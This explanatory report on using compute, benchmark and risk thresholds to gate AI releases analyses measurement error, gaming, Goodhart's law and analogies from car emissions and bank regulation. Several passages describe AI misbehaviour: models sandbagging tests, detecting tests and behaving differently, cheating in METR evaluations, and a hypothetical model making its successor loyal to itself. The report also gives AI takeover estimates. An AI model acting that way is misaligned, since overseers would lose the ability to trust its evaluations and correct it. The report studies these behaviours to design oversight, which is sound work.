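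### Many benchmarks in one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve the problem of saturation by combining many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a formula similar to those that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the results of many models. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can replace it, as long as enough models have been tested on both.

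On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, so one point is slightly less than a month of progress.

A model's score can change when Epoch AI updates its data, even if the model does not. OpenAI's o1 had 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. The difference equals only about ten days of progress, which hardly matters for following a trend. But with a legal ceiling of 142.5, that change would have made o1 illegal.

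A developer would find it harder to manipulate dozens of benchmarks than one, but a combined score, such as average prediction error, can hide the ability that matters. The score is also hard to translate into risk, because nobody can say what damage a model with 160 points could do to a power grid.

AI Futures Project suggests that the government use a measure like this index to track the abilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones. If progress was too fast, the government would change the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and safety. The measure would focus on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and include private benchmarks that companies can't train for.

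It also discusses a gate under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it scored below a set threshold. It favors a simpler rule based on age, such as allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That date is much easier to check than a score on an index of ability, but a nine-month-old model may still be dangerous.

### Low scores on purpose

Models can underperform on purpose in tests, either because a developer has trained them to or because they have learned that a high score has unwelcome consequences. AI Futures Project proposes two checks for tests of AI research ability:

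- Testers fine-tune the model on AI research tasks. If it was hiding an ability, a little training should bring the ability out.
- AI auditors read through all of the company's AI research, looking for any training that taught the model to do badly.

The AI Futures Project thinks these checks would probably work. The checks require far more access than an ordinary benchmark, since testers must be able to train the model and auditors need the company's internal records. A sudden improvement after fine-tuning could also mean that the model learned quickly, not that it had been hiding its ability. If the gate sets a maximum ability, this may not matter much, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could produce the same improvement.

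### Anthropic rates its own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures AI's role in real work rather than its answers to test questions. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Measuring how much of the work Claude led is much closer than a mathematics exam score to measuring a danger that many people worry about, AI systems that speed up their own development. It is also harder for models to reach the top of this scale, because the work changes as they improve. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

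Using Claude as the rater is understandable, because people could not easily read so much work. But if the index were a gate, a company's own models would help determine whether the company could continue. A developer would have a reason to prefer a generous rater if it wanted to advertise its progress, or a strict one if it was close to a legal limit. Replacing the rating model with a newer version could also change the index without any change in the research.

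Outside auditors could rate a random sample of the work themselves. If the index simply counted tasks, a sample of 400 tasks would be enough to estimate a 26% share to within about four percentage points. They would need access to confidential research and would have to agree with Anthropic on what it means to lead a project.

The index also can't stop a model from doing the research, because Anthropic can measure the share of work Claude leads only after giving it the work. A 30% limit could therefore block a public release, but not the internal use that pushed the share above 30%.

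## How much do measurement error and gaming damage a threshold?

Three faults can put a dangerous model on the permitted side of a threshold. The score may contain random error, so a model gets 48% on one run of a test and 51% on the next. The score may measure the wrong thing, as a hacking score does when the danger is what the model knows about biological viruses. Or the developer may deliberately change the score without making the model any less dangerous. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong ability, and it may help a developer who wants to cheat.

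### One hundred models

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A gate stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it catches 8 dangerous models, lets 2 through and holds back 9 safe ones. (All these figures are invented.)

Suppose the makers of half the caught models improve the models' scores without reducing the danger, for example by training them on the questions of an honesty test. The gate then catches 4 dangerous models and lets 6 through.

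| | No gate | Honest numbers | After gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Dangerous models released | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Safe models held back | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Dangerous share of released models | 10% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Dangerous share of held models | – | 47% | 31% |

Gaming by only four developers triples the number of dangerous releases, while the cost to the makers of safe models stays the same.

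The makers of the 9 safe models have just as much reason to improve their numbers. If they all succeed too, the gate holds back only 4 models, all of them dangerous. A regulator who investigates only those 4 would conclude that the gate never makes a mistake, even though it let 6 dangerous models through.

The results also depend on what share of models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, the same gate would hold back about 12 safe models for every dangerous one it stopped.

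### Where to put the limit

To estimate how much moving the limit trades one kind of mistake for the other, we can assume that the measurements of safe and dangerous models follow two separate bell curves with the same spread. The 80% and 10% figures then put the centres of the curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart, which determines the rate of each mistake at every other limit. The fractions in the table are averages over many groups of 100 models.

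| Limit | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 9.8 | 0.2 | 45 |
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Original | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Loose | 6.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Very loose | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 |

The best limit depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Call this ratio k. The total harm is then:

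harm = k × (dangerous models released) + (safe models held back)

Going from the original limit to the strict one prevents one dangerous release but holds back nine more safe models, so it is worthwhile if k is above 9. The loose limit is better than the original if k is below about 4, and the very strict limit is worthwhile only if k is above about 30.

Testing the models cannot determine k. If the danger is that a chatbot gives bad tax advice, k might be 2. People who think a single release could lead to human extinction would put k in the millions, which makes even the very strict limit far too loose for them. Two regulators could therefore agree on all the evidence about a model and still want very different limits.

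Gaming also makes a strict limit less worthwhile. Suppose that at any limit, half the makers of caught models get around it. The original limit then lets 6 dangerous models through and the strict one 5.5. Tightening the limit still holds back nine more safe models but now prevents only half a dangerous release, so it is worthwhile only if k is more than 18.

### Random error and guard bands

Random error widens both bell curves, so they overlap more. If it doubles their variance, and the regulator adjusts the limit so that it still holds back 9 safe models, the gate stops 5.9 dangerous models instead of 8. Averaging four independent measurements raises this to 7.3.

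Adding more measurements does not cancel an error they share, so the measurements must be independent. In the public record that Costa audited, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa points out that such results can have errors in common because they share tasks and scoring choices.

A developer can't repeat a training run just to measure its compute again. In such cases, a regulator can enforce a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two, called a guard band, should be as wide as the possible error.

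The European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The true figure can therefore be up to 1.3 times the reported one. For a model with a reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that gives:

1.3 × 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> = 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This model could be over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> even though its reported compute is 20% under it. The regulator can be sure that a model is below the threshold only if its reported figure is no more than 10<sup>25</sup> / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and sure that it is above only if the figure is more than 10<sup>25</sup> / 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A model with a reported figure between these two could be on either side of the threshold.

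It matters whether the margin is a percentage of the reported figure or the true one. If it were 30% of the true figure, a reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> could mean a true figure of 1.14 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the safe line for reported figures would be 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

In the EU's filter, a mistake in this range leads a developer to do some extra safety work or avoid it. A gate with a guard band would block the release of a model with a reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even if its true compute was well below the limit. The developer would at least have a reason to measure more carefully, since a margin of 10% would raise the safe line to 9.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

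Benchmark scores need a guard band too. xAI's 50% limit on lying, for example, applied to the 1,000 questions in MASK. If those questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%, xAI would have needed a score of about 47.4% or less. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning scored 47% and would have just passed, while Grok 4.1 with reasoning scored 49% and would have failed.

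A guard band works only if the developer reports a fair estimate. Suppose a model's true rate of lying is 51.6%, one standard error above xAI's limit. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, it has a 16% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer can test it on five such sets and report only the best result, the chance of passing rises to 58%. Developers can also choose the lower of two compute estimates, since the Commission lets them choose the method and the two usual methods often give different results. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the method and the number of tests in advance, and by requiring the developer to report every result.

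### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart made the observation behind Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can lose its connection with the goal. Their basic case is a gate in which a regulator can't observe the goal G directly, so it permits whatever has a high enough value of a proxy M.

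In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, choosing models by an imperfect proxy also favours those with lucky errors, because the proxy is the goal plus some error. If half the variation in models' MASK scores is random, a model that lies 20 points less than average in the test probably has a true rate of lying only about 10 points below average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls it the easiest variant to deal with, because someone who knows the size of the errors can correct for them.

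The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage is small when errors follow a bell curve. When enormous errors are common enough, better scores can go with worse results among the top scorers. Opus 4.8's 0% on the hacking test CyberGym is an enormous error, because the model refused every task.

**Extremal.** A relationship may hold within the observed range and break down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. OpenAI knows roughly which abilities its models had at log-perplexities between 0.99 and 0.76. A limit of 0.68 would extend that pattern to models nobody has built.

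**Causal.** The regulator's own action can break the link between a metric and safety. Suppose developers that test their models for longer have tended to release safer ones, mainly because careful developers do both. A law then requires everyone to test for 500 hours. Careless developers put in the hours without becoming careful, so testing time no longer distinguishes them from careful ones. Nobody has cheated, and the extra testing may do some good, but less than the old correlation suggested.

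**Adversarial** failures occur when someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Developers could also exploit the European Commission's rules for counting compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model and another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate training data for it. The total, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is over the threshold. But the Commission does not require developers to count compute used to generate data that is publicly accessible, so the developer could reduce its count to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> by publishing the data, without changing the model.

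The AI model could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers train a model hard against an imperfect measure of quality. It set adversarial effects aside because models were then too weak to manipulate the measure, but warned that later ones might be able to. By June 2026, METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat in its tests.

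The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and a developer can deliberately make any of the three non-adversarial ones worse. Regressional and extremal effects arise even if no developer reacts to the gate, so a regulator should expect some of them from the first day.

### The cars that passed in the laboratory

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment attached to their exhausts. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. According to a timeline from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the ICCT hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could emit low levels of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants.

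The American limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table shows results from the official laboratory test cycle and from the road, as reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
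| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A guard band would not have stopped them, because both would have passed the laboratory test even with a limit 40% lower.

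The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution in normal driving.

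Vehicle C shows that a gap between laboratory and road results does not prove cheating. It did well everywhere except on the hills. The official test may simply not represent steep roads, in which case it measured the wrong thing but nobody tampered with the result. Thompson and colleagues also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

After the researchers submitted their report in May 2014, it took more than 15 months to establish what had happened. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit to the software until 3 September 2015. By then the company had been selling the cars for about seven years.

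Other carmakers may have done the same. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before Europe began road testing in 2017. It found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined, which it took as a sign that the cars probably contained prohibited software. A carmaker that paid for genuine emission controls had to compete with others that didn't, and AI developers could face the same pressure if a rival got around a gate.

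An AI model might detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone having programmed it to. Apollo had this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volkswagen's cheating was also easier to uncover than an AI model's would be, because researchers could measure nitrogen oxides, the pollutants regulators wanted to limit, on an ordinary road, while no instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is when people use it.

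### Forty-nine employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about their staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a large bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. There was no such bulge in the United States.

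"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" examines French labour rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. It concludes that some productive firms chose to stay below that threshold, and that for firms above it the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Its main estimate of the total loss is 3.4% of France's GDP, largely because the rules interacted with wages that could not easily fall.

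But the bulge at 49 employees may consist of false reports. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the number of employees that firms declared for tax purposes with social security records of individual workers. The bulge appeared in the tax declarations but not in the social security records. The paper concluded that many employers declare too few employees so that they can ignore the labour rules, and that they face no substantial penalty for doing so. The economic cost of the rules may then be smaller than Garicano and colleagues estimated, because many firms grow past 50 employees anyway.

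The two explanations have opposite implications for a threshold. A firm that really stops at 49 employees gives up growth to avoid the rules, but its reported headcount is accurate. If a firm has 60 employees and declares 49, the threshold becomes meaningless. For AI, the first case would be a developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a compute limit, and the second would be one that trains the larger model and under-reports the compute it used.

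The French research institute IPP suggests in *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* that firms can misreport their legal headcount because it is hard to calculate and not public, so compliance depends in practice on what the employer declares. The same is true of training compute. Of the 27 closed models in Costa's sample, 19 had no public compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

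A regulator could look for the same kind of bulge in reported compute, but it would have far fewer cases. Suppose ten developers report figures just under the limit and three report figures just over it. If each figure were equally likely to fall on either side, ten or more of the thirteen would fall under the limit by chance about 5% of the time. That would justify a closer look at the ten, but it would not show which of them had lied.

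### What makes gaming harder

At best, defences against gaming restore the original result, with 8 dangerous models caught and 2 released. If one of those two is a biology model and the gate measures hacking, it will pass even without gaming.

Keeping a test secret from developers, not just from the public, stops them from training a model on the answers. xAI's restricted biology and chemistry questions were private, but xAI had helped to write them. A neutral body could hold the questions and run the test, ideally on the developer's own computers so that neither side has to hand over its secrets. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good.

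Even secret questions can leak, or developers can work out from repeated scores what the test rewards. Testers can replace the questions regularly, but then they have to make sure that the new test is as strict as the old one. Costa shows how uncertain this can be by comparing six models on MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A given difference between two models was about the same size on both tests when measured on one reasonable scale, but about twice as large on MMLU-Pro when measured on another. Keeping some old questions in each new test makes the comparison easier but gives developers more time to learn those questions.

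Testers can also vary the conditions without telling the developer. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for cheating software in its regular checks. For AI, testers could mix test questions with ordinary requests, so that a model is less likely to recognise a test.

Outside measurement makes it harder for a developer to pick the most convenient result, and it can be cheap. The award for the West Virginia project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), while Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. But the researchers could study the cars without Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders can study an AI model without the developer's permission only after its release, which is too late for a gate. Before release, they need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access,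 such as the Commission's power to evaluate models.

Different testers may also get different results. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and may work out a common approach. Until then, outside testing may reduce deliberate bias but add random error. That is usually an improvement, because random error shrinks when several testers measure the same model, provided the developer can't choose which tester's result counts.

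Penalties deter cheating only if the expected fine exceeds what the developer gains by it. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €200 million by getting a model past the gate. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Cheating would pay unless the regulator had at least a one-in-three chance of catching it, and that chance would have to be higher if courts usually imposed less than the maximum. Volkswagen's penalties came to about $7,300 per car, but the company sold the cars for years before anyone caught it.

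A generous error margin makes it harder to punish a false report. If a developer reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the true figure is 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the error is within the 30% margin the Commission allows, so the regulator would have to show that the developer did not believe its own estimate. The guidelines help a little by requiring developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

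Employees are often the only people who could prove that a company knew its reported result was misleading. They may have seen a second calculation with a higher result, or know that the company ran a test five times and reported one score. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection and monitoring of large groups of chips among the ways to verify reported compute. Protection against dismissal may not be enough for someone whose shares would lose value if the company had to delay a release, or whose team is so small that colleagues could easily guess who had spoken. Employees can also report only what they know, which may not include an ability that a model has hidden from its developer.

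## What would several measures or expert judgement add, and at what cost?

A hacking test may catch a model that falls below a compute limit, and an experienced evaluator may notice a danger that neither measure detects. Most specialists therefore want several kinds of threshold, with people weighing the results before a release. But every extra test can hold back some harmless models, and people can be mistaken, biased or under pressure.

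### A different job for each threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend a layered design:

1. Training compute selects the models that need closer study, and perhaps some early precautions such as protection against theft.
2. Tests show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer must add safeguards before going ahead.
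3. Estimates of risk inform the final decision, alongside the test results and other evidence.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a release add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack (an invented figure). Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for a decision in theory, but they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for one. They would mainly use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds.

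To do that, a company needs a model of how an ability leads to harm. A very simple one would be:

r = n × a × u

Here r is the added yearly risk of an attack, n is the number of groups that seriously try each year, a is the chance that a group gets the AI's help despite the safeguards, and u is how much that help raises the group's chance of success. If n is 2 and a is 5%, keeping r to 1 in 1,000 limits u to one percentage point, which becomes the capability threshold. If n is 20 instead, the threshold falls to a tenth of a point. If n stays at 2 but better safeguards cut a to 0.5%, the threshold rises to ten points.

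These inputs are hard to find, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

Companies also benefit from low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to aim for a particular total, but small biases still multiply. If each of five assessors understates the probability of one step by 20%, the overall estimate is about a third of what it should be.

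Better data wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An AI regulator could also set two fixed limits and use judgement only for risks that fall between them.

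The Frontier Model Forum gives compute, capability and risk much the same roles. It warns that capability thresholds alone can miss how people use a system after release. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, which it attributes to Meta. Under this approach, the developer names the catastrophes it wants to prevent and the ways a model could help cause them, then tests whether its model makes any of these newly possible. The Forum leaves open how developers should use different thresholds together, which is the hardest part of a layered design.

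### What the experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues surveyed people on which threshold should be used for which purpose. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of the 166 who took part, 116 finished the questionnaire. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
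|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
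| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

These ratings broadly support the layered design, but participants only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which is the use Koessler and colleagues most recommend. Participants from companies slightly disagreed with using compute as a filter (−0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79).

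Participants' average answer on whether a risk threshold should strictly decide deployment was exactly zero. They were much more willing to have strict rules about abilities. They agreed (1.27) that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a "red line", meaning an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One proposed red line is a system that can copy or improve itself without human approval. Such a rule would be a gate, but someone would still have to choose the tests for whether a model has crossed the line.

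The survey is weaker evidence for layering than it looks. Schuett co-wrote the paper that recommends the design, and several of the survey's definitions came from that paper. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all. A parallel public consultation used open questions. Of its 45 participants, three thought compute thresholds were sufficient on their own, and 26 wanted them to complement other kinds of threshold.

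### Two tests instead of one

Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, like the invented gate for 100 models. If either test can stop a release, and their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets out only when both tests miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If two tests each pass 90% of safe models and err independently, a safe model has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both. Requiring both therefore wrongly stops 19% of safe models, compared with 10% for one test.

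Other rules make different trades:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Two tests, either can stop a release | 4% | 19% |
| Two tests, both must object | 36% | 1% |
| Three tests, any can stop a release | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three tests, two must object | 10% | 3% |

Blocking a release only when the model fails at least two of three tests is better than relying on a single test in both columns. But it allows the release of a model that fails one test badly, which would be hard to defend if that test was about biological weapons.

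All of this depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the rule that lets either test stop a release misses 4% + 16% × ρ of dangerous models and wrongly stops 19% − 9% × ρ of safe ones. The last column of the next table shows the alternative of using one test with a limit strict enough to wrongly stop just as many safe models. That column assumes the same bell curves as the example of 100 models.

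| Correlation of errors | Missed by two tests | Safe models wrongly stopped | Missed by one stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A second test is well worth adding if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding it is barely better than tightening the first test, and it costs more to run. AI tests could easily share errors, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other and behave well in both. A benchmark score and a record of the model's behaviour during months of internal use are more likely to fail for different reasons.

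The two tests also have to test for the same danger, because a biology test won't catch a hacking danger that the hacking test missed. If each danger has only one test, a model with that danger still gets past 20% of the time, and each added test holds back more safe models. Ten independent tests for ten dangers would together hold back 65% of safe models.

### Bank capital and the case for simplicity

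Bank regulators have argued for decades about whether rules should be simple or complex, and they can check which banks failed. *The dog and the frisbee*, by Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England, makes the best-known argument for simplicity. Catching a frisbee is a hard physics problem, but a dog does it by adjusting its speed to keep its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought regulators should look for similarly simple rules.

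Two ratios can be used to measure a bank's capital, the money that absorbs its losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides it by assets weighted for risk, so safer assets count for less. A hypothetical bank with $4 billion of capital, $60 billion of government bonds and $40 billion of loans has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the bonds count as riskless and the loans count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/40, or 10%. The risk-weighted ratio should be more informative, as long as the weights are right.

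Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

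One likely reason is that the risk weights had become too complicated for the data behind them. A large bank might have to estimate thousands of values from at most 20 to 30 years of records. A formula with that many values fits chance patterns in the past data and then predicts badly.

Haldane and Madouros found that several indicators together can predict bank failure less well than one alone. Using data on 8,500 mostly small American banks, they fitted a model with five indicators, including earnings and liquidity, to random samples of banks and used it to predict which others would fail. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With samples of 1,000, it still did worse than liquidity alone.

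This is a strong argument against combining 20 benchmarks into one weighted danger score, since there is no record of catastrophic AI releases from which to estimate the weights. But the lack of a record also makes it hard to choose a single number. Haldane and Madouros could see that leverage was a good simple measure because they knew which 37 banks had got into trouble. Nobody can compare training compute and benchmark scores in that way.

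Even with that record, the right limit was unclear. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a minimum leverage ratio of about 4% would have minimised the two kinds of mistake, but that protecting the largest banks from failure would have taken more than 7%. The new international rules set the minimum at 3%.

The result also reversed among the 8,500 American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that complex measures may work better for simple banks, or that American banks, which already had to meet a leverage limit, may have bought riskier assets to earn more within it. To limit that kind of gaming, they wanted regulators to put the two ratios on a more equal footing rather than rely on one alone, and to have fewer but more experienced supervisors with more room for judgement.

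On a blog for Bank of England staff, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested combinations of measures on 76 large banks. One of the researchers, Sujit Kapadia, had also worked on the research behind Haldane and Madouros's comparison of large banks. They added a third measure, of how stable a bank's funding is, and their rule predicted that a bank would fail if it was below the minimum on any of the three.

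When the rule had to catch fewer than 80% of the failures, leverage alone did as well as all three measures together. Above that, the combination gave fewer false alarms and allowed looser limits. For a rule that caught 85% of the failures, combining the measures lowered the minimum leverage ratio from 5% to 4.15% and the minimum risk-weighted ratio from 9.04% to 5.52%, compared with using each alone. A regulator who worries much more about missing a dangerous AI model than about delaying a safe one would be in the range where combinations helped.

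Across all 76 banks, the risk-weighted ratio was the worst of the three predictors of failure, although it was the one regulators had generally relied on before the crisis. Buckmann and colleagues found that leverage predicted failure less well than the risk-weighted ratio in North America, where regulators also limited leverage, but better in the rest of the world. This fits Goodhart's law, though the regions may have differed in other ways. If Goodhart's law is the reason, a gate based on one AI measure might become unreliable sooner than a gate based on several, because developers would have only one number to improve.

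American regulators have since reduced the role of the simple ratio for the largest banks. Under a final rule that the Federal Reserve (2025) announced in November 2025, the leverage requirement is meant as a backstop to the risk-based ones. The OCC (2025), another bank regulator, explained that a strict leverage limit may discourage banks from low-risk business, because it treats a government bond like a risky loan. Similarly, if a compute ceiling counts operations used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests the same as those used to make it more capable, a developer near the limit may cut the safety training.

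A "fast-and-frugal" decision tree is a middle course between one number and a complicated formula. It consists of a few questions in a fixed order, and one answer can be enough to decide. Aikman and colleagues, who also found that simple indicators often beat complex ones for large banks, discuss such trees. The layered design for AI could take this form. The first question would be whether the model exceeded the compute threshold. If it did, the next would be whether it crossed a capability threshold, and if it did that too, the last would be whether the safeguards hold up under attack. Outsiders could follow each step, and no one would need to decide how many points of hacking ability equal a point of honesty.

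### Safety cases and evaluators inside the company

When tests disagree, or none of them covers the danger, someone has to weigh the evidence. A safety case makes that judgement easier to check because the developer has to write down its reasoning. Suppose the developer claims that a release won't significantly help hackers. It could argue that the model lacks the ability, that the safeguards prevent misuse, or both. If a new test shows that the model has the ability, the claim depends on the safeguards, so a reviewer knows to examine those next.

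The reviewer also needs to know what the company left out. AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for auditors. Some see only published information or answers to a list of questions. Others can use the company's internal systems as an employee would, and embedded auditors work inside the company. AI Futures Project says METR has had access like an employee's at Anthropic. Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators in a September 2026 essay and committed Anthropic to having them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

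Embedded evaluators can examine a model months before release, keep watching how the company uses it, and respond to what they find. In one of AI Futures Project's examples, a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. Rules about compute would leave the faulty model in use. Assessors who estimate the company's risk could lower their estimate once it withdraws the model, which gives the company a reason to do so. They could also reward the company for choosing a safer but less efficient design.

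Banking shows the risk of letting firms do their own estimating. From 1996, regulators let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for some risks. Haldane and Madouros think this made the rules "self-calibrating", if not self-regulating. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* later described signs of tighter limits on discretion as welcome.

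One check from that period would work well for AI. In 2009 the UK regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical set of assets. An AI regulator could give every assessor the same file on a hypothetical model and compare their risk estimates. If the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, it would be too early to base any decisions on them.

### A limit of 1% a month

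AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best regime if governments can run it well. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's access, would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a given period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

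That figure is only an illustration. AI Futures Project supposes that it would take a year and a half, at full speed, to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% in that case. With risk limits, it thinks the United States could cut this to about 40% and stay ahead of China. Shared among three companies, that is roughly 1% a month each. The numbers fit together: if three companies each run a 1% risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

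1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> ≈ 42%

However, a monthly limit allows more total risk the longer it lasts, so slowing down is safer only if the monthly risk also falls. If the same three companies took 30 months and used their full allowance, the chance would be about 60%.

American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a disaster far worse than a plane crash. AI Futures Project calls its 1% limit "enormously high" but expects companies would struggle to meet even that. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely would say that companies already meet the limit easily, and it would then change nothing.

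Experience would do little to settle which risk estimate was right. If the true risk of a catastrophe was 1% a month and the assessors put it at 0.1%, there would still be an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and the assessors would appear to have been right.

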